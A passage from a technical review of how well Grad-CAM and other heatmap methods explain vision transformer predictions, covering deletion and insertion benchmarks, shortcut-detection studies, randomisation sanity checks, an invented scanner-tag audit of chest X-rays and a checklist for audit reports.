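| Swin-Tiny | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

The paper claims that Grad-CAM consistently does better, but by these numbers it does worse for ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny on both datasets. The insertion scores favour Grad-CAM more clearly. It scores higher in six of the eight comparisons, ties in one and scores lower in one.

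Barekatain and Glocker describe the hook point only as a selected transformer layer and don't say what filled the removed regions in the deletion test. Their Swin comparison is also open to question, because rollout follows information into a class token and Swin doesn't have one. Jia and colleagues excluded rollout from their Swin tests for that reason. Barekatain and Glocker's results still show that the better method can change from one transformer to another on the same images, so a benchmark on DINO is a poor basis for choosing a method for ViT-B/16.

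### Later methods and the baselines they leave out

Newer papers don't always include ordinary Grad-CAM. Su and Luo tested their signed method, BiCAM, on ViT-B/16 by zeroing all 196 patches one after another. Their score amounts to insertion minus deletion, so higher is better. The method most similar to Grad-CAM in their comparison is AG-CAM, which combines attention weights with class gradients.

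| Dataset | Rollout | Chefer and colleagues' method | AG-CAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.269 | 0.340 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
| VOC, several objects | 0.148 | 0.403 | 0.427 | 0.463 |
| COCO, several objects | 0.181 | 0.398 | 0.414 | 0.441 |

BiCAM's lead on ImageNet is small and comes entirely from the half of the test that removes the least important patches first. In the half that removes the most important patches first, AG-CAM scored 0.161 and BiCAM 0.165 (lower is better). Rollout did much worse on the photographs with several objects, probably because it produces the same map for every class in the picture.

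Another experiment bears on how closely a map should follow the model's attention. Su and Luo varied the temperature that BiCAM uses to even out the attention weights. On VOC, the removal score was 0.447 at a temperature of 1, 0.463 at 2 and 0.490 at 3. They chose 2 because it best matched object outlines, although 3 better predicted the effect of removal. Raising the temperature improved the removal score here, but in the earlier single-head example it moved the map away from the true effect of zeroing a patch. That example may not carry over to BiCAM, which adds up eight blocks, or to a test that removes patches cumulatively.

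Su and Luo left ViT Shapley, a method by Covert and colleagues, out of their main comparison. ViT Shapley trains a second transformer to estimate each patch's Shapley value, and this training took about 19 hours for a single dataset. Su and Luo cite a score of 0.294 for the method on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. This score isn't directly comparable with BiCAM's 0.382 because the number of classes affects how fast a probability falls. Xie and colleagues note that Covert and colleagues evaluated ViT Shapley only on small datasets because training it takes so much computation. The published scores therefore don't show how it would compare with Grad-CAM on a 1,000-class model.

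### Evidence in favour of Grad-CAM from a test without removal

Some tests avoid the choice of fill altogether. Daroya, Sun and Maji, in *COSE*, measured whether a heatmap changes when it should. If flipping or brightening a photograph leaves the prediction unchanged, the map should stay the same, apart from being flipped with the image. The researchers call this consistency. If the prediction changes, because of a change to the photograph or because the model is at a different stage of training, the map should change too, which they call sensitivity. The COSE score is the harmonic mean of the two:

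$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2 \times \text{consistency} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

A map that never changes has perfect consistency but no sensitivity, so its COSE score is zero.

The researchers tested seven methods on five datasets with two convolutional networks and two transformers, each with two kinds of pretraining. Grad-CAM had the best score in 65% of these settings. It also had the highest overall average, at 64.7%, followed by a variant of integrated gradients that uses blur, at 63.2%. Grad-CAM had the best average on four of the five datasets for ViT-B/16 and on three for Swin-T. All seven methods scored higher on average with the transformers than with the convolutional networks.

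This is good evidence that Grad-CAM maps are fairly stable and respond to changes in a transformer's behaviour. It doesn't show that they mark the regions the model relies on, because a map can change when the prediction changes and still highlight the wrong place. In the wafer experiment, DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps had an average similarity of 0.89 under small rotations, shifts and noise, but removing the regions they highlighted had no more effect than removing random ones. Daroya and colleagues themselves point out that Grad-CAM's large bright areas make changes in the model harder to detect.

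### Correlating heatmap values with occlusion

None of these benchmarks includes a rank correlation between Grad-CAM maps and single-patch occlusion maps of the same images, so most of the evidence on how far the two disagree is indirect. A deletion score measures how well a ranking finds influential sets of regions, but two quite different rankings can get similar scores.

An experiment by Brocki and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They placed a square at random on a photograph, added up the heatmap values inside it, blurred that area and recorded the change in the logit. After 100 squares of the same size, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the heatmap sums and the logit changes. They repeated this for other square sizes and took the area under the curve of correlation against size.

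Brocki and colleagues tested a ViT with 8-pixel patches, pretrained with DINO and topped with a linear classifier, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with more than one kind of object. The table also gives their fidelity score, which uses the same formula as Su and Luo's but with logits, so the two scores aren't on the same scale. CDAM is their own element-wise method, and its integrated version applies integrated gradients to the tokens.

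| Method | Random squares | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map, last layer | 4.8 | 393 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.6 | 574 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.6 | 643 |
| Relevance propagation | 10.0 | 643 |
| CDAM | 12.2 | 632 |
| Integrated CDAM | 13.0 | 669 |

Grad-CAM and relevance propagation, a later method from Chefer and colleagues, had the same fidelity, but their heatmaps differed in how closely they tracked the effect of blurring squares. CDAM had slightly lower fidelity than Grad-CAM but a much higher score for random squares. A benchmark that reports only cumulative removal could therefore miss a substantial difference in how well heatmap values predict the effect of hiding a single region.

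Grad-CAM's score of 8.6 is an area rather than a correlation, but it shows a positive relationship overall. The relationship depended on hiding a connected region. Hiding scattered pixels instead gave a correlation below 0.1 for every method, perhaps because neighbouring pixels preserved the content.

Brocki and colleagues report placing Grad-CAM's hook point at the output of the final attention layer. Because the model classifies from its class token, the gradient there would be zero for every patch token. A blank map could hardly have matched relevance propagation on fidelity, so the software must have used a different point or included the class token in the average. Their result supports some version of Grad-CAM on this transformer, but the description isn't precise enough to identify which.

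## What an auditor can conclude from disagreement

An auditor may want to claim that a heatmap highlights a region, that one prediction depends on that region, or that the model relies on a feature across a population of images. A heatmap alone supports only the first claim, and only if the auditor specifies the map's settings and what counts as highlighted, such as the brightest tenth of patches.

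To show that a prediction depends on a region, the auditor has to change only that region and find that this affects the prediction more than making the same change to control regions. One image can't show how common the dependence is, so to support a claim about a population, the auditor has to choose the feature beforehand and repeat the experiment on images that represent the population.

Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle, in *Is our attention misplaced?*, compared maps from X-ray classifiers with radiologists' annotations. The transformers' maps agreed with the annotations on 94.7% of pixels in chest X-rays and 97.0% in mammograms, compared with 88.1% and 94.9% for a ResNet-50. They conclude that the transformers' attention is not misplaced. But their score also counts pixels that neither the map nor the radiologist marked. If the annotations covered 5% of an image, a blank map would score 95%.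 They also used attention rollout for the transformers and occlusion for the ResNet, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the method.

### Four combinations of heatmap and removal effect

In this table, a "large" effect is one well above what control regions of the same size produce.

| Heatmap | Effect of removal | Possible causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
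| Highlighted | Large | The region's content matters, or the fill has a special effect there | A second fill |
| Highlighted | Small | Other patches repeat the evidence, the class token gives the patch little attention, or the late token holds content from elsewhere | Group removal, then an element-wise map and an earlier hook point |
| Not highlighted | Large | Averaged gradients understate the patch, its content moved to other tokens, clipping hid it, or the fill has a special effect there | More control regions and a second fill, then another hook point and an element-wise map |
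| Not highlighted | Small | The region has little influence, or it repeats evidence found elsewhere and the heatmap misses it | Group removal, if the region is a plausible shortcut |

When a region is dark in the heatmap but removing it changes the model's output a lot, the first step is to test whether the effect is real by removing control regions and repeating the removal with a different fill. Trying another hook point or an element-wise map comes after that, because it can only help explain why the region is dark. One model has well over 100 possible maps, so an auditor who keeps trying will probably find one that highlights the region, and finding it adds almost nothing to the evidence that the model relies on that region.

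A region can matter even when both methods rate it as unimportant. If an X-ray has the same hospital code in two corners, hiding one code may not change the classifier's output because the other is still visible.

### A scanner tag in 200 X-rays

Suppose, with invented counts, that an auditor tests a ViT-B/16 classifier on 200 X-rays, each with a scanner tag that fits into one corner patch. The auditor covers the tag with a grey square and records whether the predicted class changes, or "flips". Then the auditor uncovers the tag and covers a control region of equal size elsewhere.

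| | Control flips prediction | Control doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag flips prediction | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Tag doesn't | 4 | 120 | 124 |
| Total | 8 | 192 | 200 |

The four images that flip both times are probably ones where the model was close to changing its answer anyway. They cancel out in the paired difference, which depends only on the images where the two interventions had different results:

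$$d = \frac{72-4}{200} = 0.34, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{200}\sqrt{72+4-\frac{(72-4)^2}{200}} = 0.036$$

The difference is 34 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 27 to 41. The interval accounts only for chance in which images the auditor sampled, and would be too narrow if several images came from the same patient. The result applies only to X-rays with a tag. If a tenth of the hospital's X-rays have one, the net effect is about 3.4 flips per 100 X-rays overall.

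Suppose the brightest tenth of the Grad-CAM heatmap covers the tag in only 12 of the 200 images. Choosing 20 patches at random would cover it in about 20 images. Even if all 12 were among the images that flipped, the heatmap didn't highlight the tag in the other 64 flipped images.

The heatmap's low values over the tag show only that the tag patch's activations, at one hook point, don't align with an averaged gradient. The model may still rely on the tag. If attention copied the tag's content into the class token in block 5, a map from block 12 could be dark over the tag even though the prediction depends on it. The occlusion test changes the input, so it captures effects through every route from that corner to the output. The auditor therefore shouldn't treat the two results as cancelling each other out.

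### What the grey square leaves open

The flips don't yet show that the model uses the tag's content. The control rules out a general reaction to grey squares, but a square in that corner may still flip the prediction for another reason, for example because it resembles another scanner's tag.

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) ran into a related problem while studying an attention head in ViT-B/16 that often concentrates on text in the corner of chest X-rays. When they covered the corner with a uniform grey square, the head's attention to it increased because the square stood out. Inpainting, which fills an area with texture from its surroundings, lowered attention to the corner in 158 of 200 images.

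Covering part of an object with colours from the picture can impair a classifier more than covering it with black. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, partly covered the objects in 80 ImageNet photographs with stripes in black, a colour from the object or one from the scene. Most of the transformers tended to do worse with the picture's colours, especially those from the scene, while classical convolutional networks did worst with black. The auditor therefore can't settle the question by picking the fill that looks most natural.

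Repeating the test with inpainting and token removal would help. If inpainting the tag flips 70 predictions and inpainting the control region flips 5, the tag's content probably matters. If the counts are 12 and 9, most of the original flips came from the grey square. (Neither method is free of missingness bias.)

Two other tests would narrow down the explanation further. The auditor can put the grey square in the same corner of X-rays that have no tag, to measure the effect of the square in that position. The auditor can also paste one scanner's tag onto another scanner's images. If the predictions then shift towards the classes common on the first scanner, the model is using the tag as information about which scanner produced the image.

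### Tests with planted shortcuts

In a real audit, nobody knows beforehand whether the model uses the tag. Researchers can create cases with a known answer by planting a shortcut in the training data. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

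To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to new images that the model had assigned to other classes and measured how often its prediction switched to the planted class. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every class and signal.

They then compared heatmaps using structural similarity (SSIM), which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The table gives the range of scores across four gradient-based methods when the shortcut was a tag. The "ideal map" marks only the tag.

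| Maps compared | Hand | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Shortcut model and normal model, both on untagged images | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

An auditor who knows about the tag can find it in the shortcut model's heatmaps. But the tag also shows up in the heatmaps of models that don't use it, almost as strongly in the case of the dog photographs. A bright tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it. The researchers had trouble detecting the blurred background with any of the four methods, even when they knew it was there.

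The last row simulates an auditor who doesn't know the shortcut and happens to look at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not reveal the problem. Their results are less clear-cut, because three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is mostly weak similarity by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the two models' maps did differ. However, an auditor rarely has a normal version of the model for comparison, and a difference between the maps wouldn't reveal a tag that isn't in the picture.

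The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. They warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. For a model that relied on a shortcut, the median rating without any explanation was 4 in both groups. With heatmaps from SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, the median was 3 in both groups, so heatmaps made people more cautious but didn't lead either group to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only when people were warned and also given explanations from TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to concepts that the user names.

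These results are similarity scores and ratings, so they don't show what share of flawed models an auditor would catch. The study also used convolutional networks and didn't test Grad-CAM, so its relevance to Grad-CAM on transformers is indirect.

Other researchers are more optimistic about detecting unknown shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect them, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on that task. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, link a prediction to specific regions of specific training images. They report that this exposes shortcuts based on small patches that conventional attribution methods miss. Searching the training data is sensible because a model can only learn a shortcut that is present there.

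### Shortcut studies on transformers

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Puyol-Antón and Hammers, 2025) criticises most heatmap audits for examining images one at a time and for assuming that people can see the shortcut. For example, a model may be able to predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray using features that a person wouldn't notice.

Their method compares heatmaps from the audited model with those from two others. One predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex, and the other predicts the intended label after training on data balanced for that attribute. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, apply the idea to individual images. They divide each heatmap into a grid and rank the cells, which gives rankings $u$ for the audited model, $v$ for the attribute model and $w$ for the balanced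 model. The shortcut score is

$$\rho = \text{corr}(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w})$$

where $r_{u|w}$ is what remains of $u$ after subtracting the part that a linear fit on $w$ predicts, and $r_{v|w}$ is the same for $v$. A high score means that the audited model and the attribute model rank the same regions unusually high or low compared with the balanced model. A region can therefore count towards the shortcut score because both models rank it lower than expected, so it need not be bright in either heatmap.

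The researchers then group images with similar patterns, because averaging across all images can hide a shortcut that appears in only some of them. They tested this with ResNet and ViT models on five datasets, including Waterbirds, whose creators deliberately linked types of birds to backgrounds. Masking the regions that the method tied to the intended task substantially reduced accuracy, which shows that the models used evidence in those regions.

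This audit is more systematic than looking at heatmaps one by one, but the auditor needs to suspect a particular attribute and train two extra models. The comparison also starts from heatmaps, so it may miss the scanner tag if the audited model's heatmap does. The evaluation measures how well the groups concentrate the model's errors, so it doesn't provide a detection rate for unknown shortcuts.

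A region can receive a lot of attention without evidence that predictions depend on it, as Muhumuza and Kalenzi found with one attention head. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, the head gave patches in the top left corner more than twice as much attention on average as those in the centre. When they switched the head off in a classifier trained to diagnose chest X-rays, 4.9% of predictions changed for images in which the head had favoured the corner, and 5.2% changed for the others. Switching off three heads at once changed about 10% of predictions, again with no larger effect on the first group.

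Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network also carry the information, so tests of the output can't detect the shortcut. That may be right, but the classifier may instead barely use the text. Their inpainting experiment doesn't distinguish the two explanations because it measured attention. Recording the classifier's predictions after inpainting the text would be a better test, since inpainting removes the information from every head at once.

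### Randomising the model's weights

Another way to check a heatmap method is to test whether its maps depend on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compute a heatmap, replace the model's weights with random ones, and compute the heatmap again. They randomize the layers one at a time, or cumulatively from the output back to the input. If the map hardly changes, an auditor can't learn much from it about the trained model.

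Grad-CAM passed this check, but the networks tested did not include transformers. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps looked much the same when the network had random weights. The results depend partly on how similarity is measured. On one large convolutional network, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores were close to those of the methods that failed.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the check as necessary for a useful explanation, but it isn't sufficient. A map can change with the weights and still be wrong about what the model uses. For instance, a map made by weighting ViT-B/16's final patch tokens with the class token's gradient would pass, even though the readout doesn't use those tokens.

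Random noise passes even more easily. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point to one factor in the formula for SSIM:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two maps within a small window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If the two maps are independent noise, their expected covariance is zero and the score is close to zero. That counts as an excellent result, so noise improves a method's result on this check.

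Failing the randomisation check isn't always conclusive either. In experiments by Binder and colleagues, guided backpropagation did poorly on randomisation but clearly beat several gradient methods on an occlusion test. One reason is that connections that skip a layer still pass information on when that layer's weights are random, so a faithful map should keep some of its original pattern. Transformers have such connections around every attention step and feed-forward network, so the same caution probably applies to them.

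*Disentangling Visual Transformers* compares heatmaps from before and after the model's weights are randomised, and takes low similarity as a sign that the regions its method highlights are the ones the model uses. That conclusion is too strong, because the check never changes the image and so doesn't test whether those regions affect the prediction. The check can still catch software mistakes. For example, a Grad-CAM map taken from the output of the last block stays blank whatever the weights are, and the check would expose this immediately.

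### The workflow of Jia and colleagues

Jia and colleagues propose an eight-step audit workflow for industrial inspection. The auditor decides what the explanation is for (step 1), establishes how well the classifier performs (steps 2 and 3), and chooses an explanation method that suits the model's readout (step 4). The auditor then tests the heatmaps by removing regions, with random orders, RISE and different fills as controls (steps 5 and 6). If the heatmaps fail, the auditor looks for the cause (step 7), and step 8 is to decide how far anyone may rely on them in practice.

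Most of this is good advice. Deciding on the purpose first matters because a map that helps a technician find a scratch may be poor evidence about the classifier. The controls are also the right ones for testing a heatmap.

The rule in step 4 has less support. It recommends Grad-CAM for models that end in a grid of spatial features, including Swin, and attention rollout for models with a class token. The idea is that an explanation should be more faithful if it is based on the same operations the model uses to gather information. On the wafer maps, ViT-Tiny with rollout did have the best deletion score in eight of the nine classes.

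The paper's other deletion results count against the rule. In the wafer test, Grad-CAM did no better than a random deletion order on the two convolutional networks for which the rule recommends it, and RISE beat rollout on ViT-Tiny.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their rule addresses compatibility and doesn't guarantee the best explanation. They recommend RISE as a reference for offline audits. But RISE mostly did worse than Grad-CAM on the photographs of defective products, so a single reference method isn't enough either. The readout is most useful for ruling out methods that can't work, such as rollout on a model without a class token. Choosing among the rest requires testing them on the model in question.

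The workflow also tests heatmaps rather than suspected features. A heatmap could get a good deletion score by highlighting the lungs in most X-rays and still miss the scanner tag. An auditor who suspects the classifier relies on the tag has to add a separate test that changes the tag.

### Using Grad-CAM to suggest regions

Grad-CAM is still worth using. For 200 X-rays, it needs only 200 forward and 200 backward passes, while occluding every patch separately takes 39,400 forward passes and RISE with 4,000 masks takes 800,000. Grad-CAM's heatmaps can also reveal regions that nobody had thought to test. If they keep highlighting the same corner, the auditor can hide it and a few control regions with little extra computation.

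In their shortcut study, Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the suspected signal and computing the map for the class linked to it. When the auditor doesn't suspect a particular signal, it makes sense to include images from every scanner and hospital, as well as images the model misclassified with high confidence.

Grad-CAM shouldn't be the only source of suggestions for what to test, because it would probably have missed the tag in the invented audit. A small occlusion test can find regions that Grad-CAM misses. Hiding each patch in turn in 20 of the X-rays takes 3,940 forward passes. If the tag had the same effect there as in the full set, hiding it would flip about 8 of the 20 predictions. The tag would be in the same corner each time, so the auditor could then test that corner on the remaining images.

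### Details to include in an audit report

Many of the papers that Wall and colleagues examined didn't explain how they had adapted Grad-CAM, which makes their heatmaps hard to interpret or reproduce. A report that compares a heatmap with an occlusion test should state:

- the exact model and weights, the image preprocessing, and whether the readout uses a class token or an average;
- the class under examination, and whether each method used its logit or its probability;
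- the heatmap's hook point, how it weighted the gradients, what happened to the class token and to negative values, and the range of values before rescaling;
- the size and position of each hidden region, how it lines up with the patch grid, and whether the auditor chose it before seeing any results;
- every fill or form of token removal, and the control regions for each;
- where the images came from, how the auditor selected them, and whether several show the same patient or object;
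- the paired counts, the difference and its interval, along with the results of any group removals;
- all the hook points, fills and regions that the auditor tried, including those that gave the opposite result.

The auditor could conclude from the grey-square results alone that the classifier's predictions for tagged X-rays often depend on what is in that corner. The report would also have to state that the auditor has not yet separated the effect of removing the scanner tag from the effect of adding a grey square.
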